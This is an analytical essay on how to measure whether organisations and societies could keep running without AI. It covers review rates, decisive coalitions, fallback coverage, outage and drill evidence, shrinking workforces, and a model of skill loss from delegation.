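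Reviewing more cases doesn't necessarily raise effective review. If the same staff had to review all million decisions in the same hours, they would have less than a third as much time for each one. If the catch rate then fell from 40 to 10 percent, effective review would drop from 12 to 10 percent, even though the agency could accurately report that a person reviews every decision.

### Who could decide the outcome

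Review rates treat every decision as a single case with at most one reviewer, but groups such as boards, committees and courts make many important decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, to measure who holds power in such groups.

Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a set of participants who can settle the outcome if they agree. A coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

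A panel of five officials might decide by majority vote which hospital projects to fund. Any three can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If the ministry gives two of the seats to AI systems, only one of those coalitions consists entirely of people, but the AI systems still can't decide anything without a person's vote. If the ministry gives them a third seat, the AI systems can approve a project without any human vote, and the two remaining officials can approve nothing without an AI's support. The officials might read every proposal carefully throughout, so the unreviewed share would stay at zero even as people lost control of the panel.

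Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people lose influence. Fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may gain decision-making power of their own, or AI may control which options people consider. As an example of the third, suppose all five panel members are human but an AI draws up the shortlist. A project then needs the AI's selection as well as three votes, so the AI belongs to every coalition that can get a project approved. An analyst who modelled only the vote would leave the AI out.

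The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be an AI able to settle everything alone, but it could also be a single official with the same power, so an analyst has to check who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions are left.

The approach is convincing for bodies with clear voting rules, but much harder to apply to a hospital ward or a ministry, where nobody has written down whose agreement is needed. Formal powers can also be misleading. In the SCHUFA case, the bank had the formal power to lend, so a count of coalitions based on its rules would have left out the scoring company. The analyst would need data on how often people override the AI, which brings back the problem of override rates.

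Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop tests of how AI changes human decision-making, and that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as the military and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations track the make-up of these coalitions over time, because no single change will look catastrophic, and assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it would require keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures. Only the last of these four recommendations, assessing whether human decision-making could be restored, would measure dependence directly.

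### Delegation and dependence

A high unreviewed share shows that people have delegated decisions, but it shows dependence only if they couldn't take those decisions back. TikTok made 154 million automated decisions in half a year. If a person needed 30 seconds for each, about 1,400 full-time moderators could make them all, and a large company could probably afford that many. Finding the offending posts would be much harder, because without software the moderators would have to search everything that users upload. TikTok therefore probably depends on automation more for finding posts than for making the decisions that the unreviewed share counts.

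A low unreviewed share can be just as misleading. In a hospital where software drafts a report on every scan and a radiologist signs each one, the unreviewed share is zero. But if the radiologists have worked this way for ten years, some may no longer be able to read a scan without the draft, and the hospital would be in serious trouble if it lost the software. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related distinction between overreliance and overdependence, either of which can occur without the other. Overreliance is a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, while overdependence is a lasting habit of substituting the AI for one's own judgement.

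The hospital could find out which problem it has by adding one step to a seeded-error test. Suppose its radiologists catch only 40 percent of the errors planted in drafts, and it then gives them similar scans with no draft. If they read 95 percent correctly, they still have the skill but aren't paying attention to the drafts, and fewer scans per shift might help. If they read only 60 percent correctly, they are losing the ability to read scans themselves, and more time for checking drafts won't help much.

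## Measuring whether services could run without AI

Even if a hospital's radiologists can still read scans well without an AI draft, there may be too few of them to get through a day's scans that way. To judge its dependence, the hospital needs to know how much of its essential work it could do without the software, and how soon.

An analyst can find out whether a service could run without AI by asking people, watching what they refuse to give up, studying real interruptions, or switching the AI off in a planned drill. The evidence gets stronger in that order because it relies less on what people imagine they would do, but it also gets more expensive and disruptive to collect.

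### Fallback coverage

*Fallback coverage* is the essential output that the fallback can deliver, divided by the essential output required. Suppose a benefits office's contact centre gets 10,000 requests a day. About 4,000 are essential, such as reports of a missing payment, and the rest can wait. AI handles 70 percent of all requests. In an emergency, each worker could handle 60 requests a day by keeping answers short.

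With 80 staff, the office could handle 4,800 requests a day without AI. It receives 4,000 urgent requests a day, so its fallback coverage is 4,800/4,000, or 120 percent. If it cut its staff to 60, they could handle 3,600 requests a day. Coverage would fall to 90 percent, and 400 people with an urgent problem would get no answer on each day without AI.

The office's ordinary statistics don't show the change. AI still handles 7,000 requests a day, and the staff handle the other 3,000, or 50 each instead of about 38. Callers get the same service as before the cut.

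The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that everyone comes to work, that they can keep up the emergency pace, and that someone already knows which 4,000 requests are essential. If AI normally sorts the requests, people would have to do that too. At 15 seconds per request, sorting 10,000 requests takes about 42 hours of work, or a seven-hour shift for six workers.

| Assumption | Coverage with 80 staff | Coverage with 60 staff |
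|---|---|---|
| Everyone works and handles 60 requests a day | 120% | 90% |
| One worker in ten is absent | 108% | 81% |
| Six workers sort requests | 111% | 81% |
| The pace drops to 45 a day as people tire | 90% | 68% |
| All three problems at once | 74% | 54% |

Even the larger staff might therefore fail if AI were withdrawn for a long time, and any published coverage figure should state how long the office could sustain that coverage.

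Staff are only one part of a fallback, which needs five things:

- Staff who know the work, and whom no other team is counting on for its own fallback.
- Current procedures that a worker can follow without AI, and that match this year's benefit rules.
- Equipment for everyone who would take part, including desks, phones and computer accounts.
- Data that people can find and read by themselves. If only the AI can search a claimant's 200-page file, the caseworker may have the file and still be unable to use it.
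- Legal authority to act. Temporary staff may have no right to see claimants' records, and the rules may let only senior officials approve an emergency payment.

The scarcest of the five determines the coverage. If the office has 80 trained workers but only 50 accounts on the payment system, it can handle 3,000 requests a day and its coverage is 75 percent. If it had no accounts, its fallback would be fictional in the sense used in *The AI Resilience Gap*.

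### Asking people

The office's manager could estimate the coverage, but would probably be too optimistic without having tried working without AI. Some surveys avoid this problem by offering people a trade instead of asking them for a prediction.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users of generative AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. They analysed answers from 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share of people who refused each amount to estimate how much money users would want in return for giving up the tools.

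In March 2026, half of users would have accepted about $11 to give up AI for a month. For 2025, the paper gives this figure as both $2.27 and $3.39. The 2026 average was $124.50, up from $98. Most users could apparently do without AI for a month with little trouble, but 12 percent turned down even $500. The average includes those people at $500 each, which accounts for about $60 of it. If they would really have wanted $2,000, the average would be about $300.

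Multiplying the average by the number of American users gives a total value of $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the same survey, puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the total rose because more people used AI.

These figures are better evidence about convenience than about dependence. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer hypothetical questions inaccurately. They add that users' loss from a year without AI might be more than twelve times their loss from a month without it, and that respondents may have overlooked AI inside search engines and other products.

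A bigger problem for measuring dependence is that the price reflects only the harm to the user. A contact-centre worker might give up AI for $20, while callers who can't get through as a result lose far more. Respondents presumably also imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it. If the people around them lost it too, a student might want less money, because nobody would fall behind, and a programmer might want more, because no colleague could help out with an AI tool.

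### What people refuse to give up

A refusal that costs someone money is more convincing than an answer to a hypothetical question. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered many such refusals while trying to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task, paid them $50 an hour, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

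Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers in METR's study said they had kept some tasks out of it because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided listing tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR also found it harder to recruit and retain developers.

In an earlier study, from the first half of 2025, METR found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In the new study, returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less time. Because of the refusals, METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit, since the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most.

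The error can be large. Suppose a team has 80 tasks that take five hours each with AI and six without, and 20 tasks that take two hours each with AI and 20 without. The whole workload takes 440 hours with AI and 880 without, or twice as long. If the developers keep the second group of tasks out of the study, the remaining tasks take 400 hours with AI and 480 without, so losing AI seems to add only 20 percent.

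People who refuse to work without AI may still be able to. The developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks evidently expected to be able to finish them. Pay probably mattered too, since METR had paid $150 an hour in the earlier study and thinks that lowering the rate contributed to the refusals. In an emergency, an employer could offer more pay or order people to do the work. The study is good evidence that programmers now find working without AI unpleasant, but it can't show how much software they would produce if they had no choice.

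METR's difficulties can also arise when testing a service. If a benefits office lets teams volunteer to work without AI, the least dependent teams will volunteer, and the test will overstate how well the office can manage without it. The result will also be too favorable if staff choose which cases to handle, or if the office ignores cases they never finish.

### Italy without ChatGPT

A real interruption is better evidence than a voluntary study because people can't opt out of it. The best-known one began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lasted until late April. Two economists studied the block's effect on programmers twice and reached quite different conclusions.

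In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared over 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italians' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. They measured output by whether a user published a release (a finished version of a program), which happened on only about 2.4 percent of user-days. Other measures, such as total actions on GitHub, showed no significant fall.

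Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which used data on more than 36,000 people and broader measures of output. They found no significant overall effect on output over the first four working days. Italians closed fewer issues, however, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. Less experienced users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down.

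The first paper's results could mean that Italian programmers depended heavily on ChatGPT, and the second's that they hardly needed it. The second is more reliable because it uses a larger sample and doesn't rely on a rare event. But neither paper shows how programmers would manage without AI, because GitHub Copilot, which completes code, and the chatbots Claude and Bard still worked in Italy. Searches for virtual private networks, which let users get round such blocks, also jumped after the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that time spent getting round the ban may have caused the fall in output.

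ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, so nearly every programmer had recent practice working without it. A similar ban today would remove much better tools from people who have used them for years.

### When AI services break down

AI services now fail often enough for researchers to compare many outages. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers in 2025 and 2026. He combined it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which people trade digital currencies, some by writing programs that profit from small price differences. The blockchain records when a trader releases a new program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could separate an outage's effect on writing software from its effect on running it.

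When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour outage, trading programs that were already running kept trading normally, but the number of accounts releasing new ones fell to 67 percent of its usual level that day. It was 82 percent the next day, 66 percent the day after, and 123 percent on the fourth day.

Over the first three days, releases fell short by 0.85 of a normal day's total. On the fourth day, traders made up 0.23 of a day, roughly a quarter of the shortfall. They may have made up the rest later or not at all, but four days of data are too few to tell. The estimated fall over all four days was about 15 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 31 percent.

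Traders have to keep rewriting the running programs as markets change, so a year without AI could harm trading even though eight hours did not. The same may be true of a bank whose payment software runs without AI but whose engineers can no longer update it without help.

Researchers have found smaller effects on stock markets. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) reports that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially in the shares of companies with fresh news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimates that private investors' trading volume falls by 5.6 percent during outages. That average includes investors who never use ChatGPT. If ChatGPT users normally accounted for a fifth of the trading, their own trading must have fallen by 28 percent. Even so, a few hours of reduced share trading does not amount to losing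 an essential function.

Wu cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, probably because they had learned from its suggestions. An outage can therefore reveal skills that people gained from AI as well as skills they lost.

### Why short outages mislead

A short outage can make a service look less dependent on AI than it is, because people postpone their work. If the benefits office lost AI for three hours of an eight-hour day, about 2,600 requests would pile up. The AI could clear them that evening, bringing the day's total to the usual 10,000. The total would be the same even if the staff had processed none of those requests by hand, so it doesn't measure whether they could.

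But the same outage could also make the office look more dependent than it is. Hourly measurements might at first show people handling none of the AI's usual requests, because nobody would yet have found the old procedures, moved staff from other duties or decided which requests could wait. A week later, the office might be handling all 4,000 essential requests.

No standard correction can fix this, because an analyst who sees only a short outage doesn't know which error is larger. The office can learn more by recording output every hour and following it for a week or two after the outage. It should also note whether staff waited, switched to another AI or did the work themselves, because only the hours in which they did the work themselves are evidence about the fallback.

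Outages that hit several providers at once are particularly useful for this measurement because people have fewer AI substitutes. Slater-Robins (2026) reports in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of two to three hours in early September 2026. This came close to a loss of all frontier models, although Google was not affected. However, the disruptions were short enough that most people could wait for service to return, which limits their value as a test of whether services could run without AI.

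### Outages that didn't involve losing AI

In mid-November 2026, failures hit US aviation, banks and Microsoft's email program Outlook. On Friday 13 November, the US aviation authority grounded flights nationwide for about five hours. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. According to *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026), the transportation secretary blamed a router that failed during routine maintenance.

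AI may have contributed to some of the other failures. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) attributes the wave to updates to old systems, hurried repairs of weaknesses that AI had found, and attacks, some by people using AI. But none of those causes is a loss of AI, so the failures tested whether organisations could cope without their networks, email or banking software.

An organisation that copes with a network failure may still be unable to work without AI. A hospital that has practised writing notes on paper for a day, for example, hasn't tested whether its radiologists could read every scan unaided for six months. In other ways, losing AI would be easier than losing the whole network, because staff would still have phones, email and electronic records.

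The grounded flights also show the difference between stopping safely and continuing to operate. Grounding aircraft protects passengers, but no flights depart. A service whose only plan for losing AI is to stop safely has zero fallback coverage.

### Switching AI off on purpose

A planned drill avoids many of these problems because the organisers choose which AI to switch off and for how long, and can make sure that someone counts the output. Suppose the benefits office, which still has 80 staff, runs a drill in one of its four regions. The region has 20 staff and gets 2,500 requests a day, of which 1,000 are essential. Before the drill, the office has to settle six things.

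| Element | The office's choice |
|---|---|
| Scope | All AI in the region, including the software that sorts requests |
| Notice | Two weeks for the first drill, none for the second |
| Duration | Ten working days |
| Output measured | Essential requests resolved each day, and errors in a random sample |
| Reversion time | Working days before the region can resolve 1,000 essential requests a day |
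| Safety limits | AI returns if an essential request waits more than three days or errors double |

*Reversion time* is the time a service needs to reach acceptable output without AI. Suppose the region resolves 300 essential requests on the first day, 650 on the second, 925 on the third and 1,100 a day from the fourth. Its reversion time is three working days, and its measured coverage is 110 percent, a little below the 120 percent the office had calculated.

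If the office had decided that claimants could bear at most two days of reduced service, the region would fail the test despite having enough staff. By the end of the third day, 1,125 essential requests would be waiting. The staff could clear only 100 of them a day on top of new requests, so the backlog would last more than two weeks. If the delay arose because nobody could find the procedures, keeping printed copies and the right computer accounts ready could save more time than hiring more people, and at lower cost.

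Advance notice affects the result of a drill, so the office should run drills with and without it. If the region takes one day to recover with notice and three without, preparing in advance shortens recovery by two days.

The drill has to last long enough that staff can't postpone the work. Ten days is long enough, but it can't show whether staff could keep up the pace for a year. They may also work unusually hard because they know the drill will end. Drills of several lengths would help and supply some of the evidence missing from estimates of the elasticity of substitution.

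The office should choose the region by lot, since a region that volunteers may be unusually well prepared. It should compare the region with the other three over the same ten days, in case the drill falls in a busy period. It also has to check that nobody gets round the drill by using a chatbot on a personal phone, much as Italians got round the ban by using private networks.

Switching off AI in an ambulance control room or an intensive care unit could cost lives. A safer method is to leave the AI running but hide its advice from the staff. A supervisor sees both the advice and the staff's decisions, and steps in if a patient might come to harm. Comparing the two also shows how often people do better or worse than the AI. This test is less realistic than a drill with the AI switched off, because everyone knows that help is available. Running it on a quiet night would reduce the danger further,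 but the results would be weak evidence of how well staff would cope on a busy afternoon.

Even a successful drill creates a backlog. Over ten days, the region would postpone up to 15,000 requests that can wait, and the AI would have to handle them afterwards. Testing one region at a time limits the backlog and means other regions can send help if something goes wrong. The office should record any help it uses, because none would be available in a national withdrawal.

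### Replacing a model and working without one

A drill in which staff switch to another AI model does not measure whether they could work without AI. A report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees is about switching between models. The chairs warn that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are building on Chinese open-weight models (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider them a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years.

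That forecast may be too pessimistic, since the Pentagon replaced Claude faster than one of its contractors had expected. But the Pentagon was a single customer acting on a presidential order. Thousands of companies with customised models might need much longer, because each would have to adapt and test its replacement.

Even if the forecast is right, it is about how hard it would be to change AI suppliers, not how hard it would be to work without AI. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. A company that followed this advice would use as much AI as before, and its staff might be no better able to work without it.

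The two abilities are connected, though, because a service may have to work without AI while it prepares a replacement. Suppose the contact centre uses a Chinese model and needs six weeks to adapt and test an American one. If the government gives six weeks' notice of a ban on the Chinese model, the centre can keep using it until the new one is ready. If the ban takes effect overnight, the centre has to rely on its fallback for 30 working days. At 120 percent coverage, it could answer every essential request once its staff had reverted to working by hand. At 90 percent, at least 12,000 essential requests would go unanswered in that time.

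## Which measures change before the capacity is lost

A benefits office that reaches 120 percent coverage in a drill can run without AI today, but it may already be too late for its managers to keep it that way. If experienced staff are leaving and replacements take years to train, coverage can still be above 100 percent on the last date when managers could act in time to prevent the loss. A useful warning has to come before that date.

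### A workforce that shrinks slowly

The benefits agency stopped recruiting altogether, which is easy to notice. More often, an employer just recruits fewer people. Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists who can read scans without AI, and would need 700 of them to keep essential care going if it lost AI. Each year 5 percent leave and 50 newly qualified radiologists join. Hospitals then cut training places because they expect software to read most scans. Training takes five years, so five years later the number joining drops to 15 a year. Counting from that drop, the number of radiologists after t years is:

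S = 300 + 700 × 0.95ᵗ

The number falls towards 300, because at that size the 5 percent who leave each year equal the 15 who join. It starts 700 above that level, and the gap shrinks by 5 percent a year.

S falls below 700 after 10.9 years. Since training takes five years, hospitals have to restore the training places by year 5.9. At that point there are still 817 radiologists, so fallback coverage is 117 percent (817/700). An alarm set at 100 percent would go off five years too late.

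| Signal | Year it appears | Time left before the last safe date |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals cut training places | −5 | 10.9 years |
| Fewer newly qualified radiologists join | 0 | 5.9 years |
| The workforce falls to 900 | 3.0 | 2.9 years |
| The workforce falls to 800 | 6.6 | None (8 months late) |
| The workforce falls to 700 | 10.9 | None (5 years late) |

The same arithmetic gives a warning level for intake. A workforce of 700 loses 35 people a year, so if intake stays below 35, the workforce will eventually fall below 700. That takes 27 years if 30 people join each year, and seven years if none do.

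These dates also depend on how many radiologists leave and how much practice they lose, which a count of newcomers doesn't show. If 8 percent leave each year, perhaps because checking software all day is dull, the number falls below 700 after 5.5 years, and the last safe date comes only six months after intake drops. Restoring intake to 50 wouldn't then keep the number at 700, because 56 would leave each year. If only 5 percent leave each year, but for lack of practice the average radiologist can also read 2 percent fewer scans unaided each year, capacity falls below the required level after 6.6 years, which leaves less than two years to restore training.

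Early signals also produce false alarms. Suppose intake averages 50 but is typically about 15 higher or lower, because budgets and students' choices change. Fewer than 35 people will then join in about one year in seven, even when nothing is wrong. Hospitals could wait for two such years in a row, which would happen by chance only about once in 40 years. Waiting would use up one of the 5.9 years they have to act, which is acceptable here. If 8 percent were leaving each year, waiting would be a mistake, because the last safe date would pass in the meantime.

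### Junior hiring at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic's study of its own workforce shows a similar pattern. Junior staff fell from 27 percent of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent by 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It suggests the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy.

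At Anthropic, the junior share of hires fell by two thirds and the junior share of staff by one third, so hiring changed faster than the workforce, as in the radiologist example. The difference would be larger in most organisations, because Anthropic tripled in size in a year. Most of its staff are therefore recent hires, and a change in hiring soon affects the whole company.

That growth also makes the shares misleading. If technical hiring tripled too, from 100 people a year to 300, a fall in the junior share from 27 percent to 9 percent would still leave 27 junior hires a year. The number of technical jobs at Anthropic did keep growing, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. To judge whether a fallback is shrinking, an analyst needs the number of people who join and the number who leave.

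The six-to-one ratio is even harder to interpret. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), Anthropic adds up the time of all agents in a session, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes that employees work 40 hours a week. An engineer who runs ten agents for an hour therefore adds ten agent hours. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the ratio would halve, even though the engineer would depend on it just as much.

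AI probably caused part of the change in hiring. In an April survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The junior share hardly changed in non-technical departments.

Anthropic is a poor guide to what will happen in a hospital, though. It sells the AI it uses, and it released no raw data for others to check the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report, since the company may soon sell shares to the public. Anthropic can also hire experienced engineers whom other firms trained, so hiring few juniors doesn't endanger its supply of senior staff for now. But if every firm stops hiring juniors, there will eventually be no senior engineers, as the software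 engineer Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) covers 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The interviews cover far more workplaces than the study of Anthropic's own staff, but every company is an Anthropic customer, and 58 companies can't show how common the pattern is. They suggest that layoffs are a poor warning sign, because a firm that stops replacing people who leave can lose most of its ability to work without AI before it lays anyone off.

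Payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, give better evidence that the pattern is general. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used them to show that in AI-exposed occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The result held when technology firms were left out. The data end in September 2025, so they don't cover the much more capable agents of the past year.

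Unemployment figures can miss a fall in the hiring of young people, because young recruits are a small part of the labour force. In July 2026 Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Fortune, 2026). An earlier paper he co-wrote found no systematic rise in unemployment in occupations exposed to AI, but it did find tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 (TechInformed). Intake has probably fallen in some occupations, but a hospital or grid operator would still have to count its own recruits to know whether its intake has fallen.

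### A model of skill and delegation

Counting people also doesn't show whether those who stay are losing their skills. *The enrichment paradox*, published by Park, Kim and Han in March 2026, models how skill and the use of AI affect each other. It has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is people's ability to do the work themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI, D̄ is the average of D across society, and K is how capable the AI is.

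In the first equation, people learn by doing the tasks they haven't delegated, at a rate set by α. Learning slows as they approach full ability and when they have little skill. Because of the small constant ε, people can relearn slowly even from nothing. The last term represents forgetting, at a rate set by β, and it grows as people delegate more.

In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K > H) and less when it is worse. The strength of this response is γ. They also copy each other, with strength δ.

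The model has two stable states, meaning states that nearby societies move towards. In one, which is stable as long as K is below 1, people have full ability and delegate nothing. In the other, which is stable for any K, people delegate everything and can do nothing themselves. When both are stable, a society's starting point determines which it reaches.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some random variation. Average ability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90, and 0.05 when K was 0.95. The fall was steepest near K = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold.

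That threshold depends heavily on the starting point. Each simulated person begins with an ability of about 0.8, so an AI with K = 0.85 is better than most of them, and they immediately start delegating more. When Park and colleagues solved the equations for a society that starts with an ability of 0.95 and delegates 2 percent of its tasks, ability stayed near 1 for every K below 1. The 0.85 threshold therefore applies to one simulated population and is not a general limit on how capable AI can safely become.

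### How much delegation is too much

The first equation also gives the level of delegation at which ability starts to fall. At that level learning and forgetting cancel out, so α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) = βHD. Solving for D gives:

D* = α(H + ε)(1 − H) / [α(H + ε)(1 − H) + βH]

Park and colleagues fitted a learning rate of α = 0.013 and a forgetting rate of β = 0.004 to school test scores, with ε = 0.01. For people with an ability of 0.9, learning contributes 0.013 × 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.00118 and forgetting 0.004 × 0.9 = 0.0036. The threshold D* is therefore 0.00118/(0.00118 + 0.0036), or about 25 percent. If these people delegate more than that share of their tasks, their ability declines.

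The 25 percent figure is too uncertain for a service to adopt as a safety limit. Within the paper's 95 percent range for α, the estimate runs from 17 to 49 percent. With the values Park and colleagues used in their simulations, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, it is 14 percent.

Even past the line, ability collapses only if delegation keeps rising. If people with an ability of 0.9 delegate 40 percent of their tasks and keep to that share, their ability falls to about 0.80 and stops, because people with more left to learn gain more from practice. In the first time step (presumably a year, given the school data), ability would drop by less than 0.001, far too little for a skills test to detect. The share of work that people still do without AI would already have changed, so it should give an earlier warning than their test results.

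The simulations suggest that people have to do a fairly large share of their tasks unaided to keep their ability. With K at 0.9, requiring them to do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised their final ability from 0.16 to 0.31. They had to do two fifths unaided before their final ability passed 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

### Does the evidence support the model?

Park and colleagues compare the model with studies of four skills, but each study supplies only one usable number. For example, doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks found 21 percent fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. From this, Park and colleagues calculate β as −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or 0.02 a week. A formula with one free number can match any single result exactly, so the match is no evidence for the model, as they acknowledge.

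The calculation also leaves out learning, and including it can give strange results. In one of the studies, 38 percent of airline pilots failed a test of awareness after long use of autopilots. The paper treats this as a 38 percent fall in ability and gets β = 0.002 a month, with α fixed at 1. With those values in the full equation, pilots with an ability of 0.9 would decline only if they delegated more than 98 percent of the task. A failure rate is also a poor measure of lost ability, because if many pilots were only just good enough to pass, a small decline could make 38 percent of them fail.

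Another of the four studies found that students who used GPT-4 freely scored 17 percent lower on unassisted exams than students who hadn't used it. The paper counts this as forgetting, but the students were still learning the material, so they may never have acquired the skill.

The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model uses the share of people with internet access to represent delegation and, with three fitted parameters, explains 94.6 percent of the variation in 102 scores. But ChatGPT was released in November 2022, after pupils had taken that year's test, so none of these scores reflects delegation to AI chatbots. Internet access also rose in every country while many other things changed, including curricula and who attends school. Park and colleagues accept that the scores can't establish the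 cause.

The close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. The model needs a starting level for each country and presumably takes it from the first score. Finland scores well above Indonesia every time, so a forecast that each country would repeat its first score would probably fit well too. The scores also change only gradually, so they can't show whether ability collapses at a threshold. The paper describes the threshold as a hypothesis.

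To estimate K for real AI systems, Park and colleagues divided a model's exam score by an expert's, capped the ratio at 1, and averaged it over four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57 and GPT-4 gets 0.86, so by this measure AI passed the threshold in March 2023. But GPT-4 couldn't do a doctor's job, even though it could match experts on a medical exam. The result is also fragile, because a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam score reduces its average to 0.83, just under the threshold.

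Even if the method were sound, it would not work as an alarm now. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored 0.96, and today's much stronger models presumably reach the maximum of K = 1. At that value the equations have no stable state in which people keep their skills, so every service would get the same warning, including those whose staff still do most of the work themselves.

### Slower recovery as a warning

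*The enrichment paradox* suggests watching for *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer to recover from small shocks as it approaches a tipping point. A ball in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. If the bowl gets shallower, the ball takes longer, though it still comes to rest in the same place. Scheffer and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, argued that lakes, climates and financial markets might all behave this way. They described two other signs of the same process: each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, and the measurements vary more overall.

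Recovery also slows in the Park model as K approaches 1. Near full ability, a small temporary rise in delegation fades at a rate of γ(1 − K). With γ = 0.5, it takes about 7 time steps to fall to 37 percent of its initial size when K is 0.7, 13 when K is 0.85, and 200 when K is 0.99. Recovery from a shock that lowers only people's ability doesn't slow in this way, because it depends on how fast they learn, which K doesn't affect.

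A hospital could therefore look for slowing down in how its staff use AI. Suppose a flu outbreak in 2027 leaves the hospital short of radiologists, and it lets software report most scans for a week. The radiologists are back to reading their usual share within two weeks. After a similar outbreak in 2029, this takes six weeks. The software's average share of scans might be almost the same in both years, but the habit of using it has become harder to reverse.

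However, recovery may slow too late to give warning, or not slow at all. In the Park simulations, ability collapses near K = 0.85, when the recovery time calculated from the equations is only twice its value at K = 0.7. Random variation pushes people into dependence before the state of full ability becomes unstable. One large shock, such as a budget cut that closes every training programme, could also remove a society's fallback without any earlier change in recovery times.

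In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) identified a flaw in how researchers had tested these signals. They simulated systems that weren't approaching a tipping point but occasionally jumped to another state by chance. When they looked only at the runs that had jumped, they often found apparent warning signals before the jump. Studies that examine only past collapses can therefore make the signals look more reliable than they are.

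How far slowing down can be trusted as a warning also depends on how many services keep their fallback. Suppose 10 of 100 services will lose theirs, and slowing down appears in 8 of those 10 but also in 18 of the other 90. In a study of only those 10, the warning would seem to work 80 percent of the time, but only 8 of the 26 warnings across all 100 services would be correct.

Later tests gave mixed results. Veraart and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, grew cyanobacteria under increasingly stressful light and regularly removed some of them. The population recovered more slowly as it neared collapse, as the theory predicts. But O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, found that most early warning signals did no better than chance in lake records. Services are more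 like lakes than laboratory cultures, because many things about them change at once. Nobody appears to have tested the signals on services that use AI.

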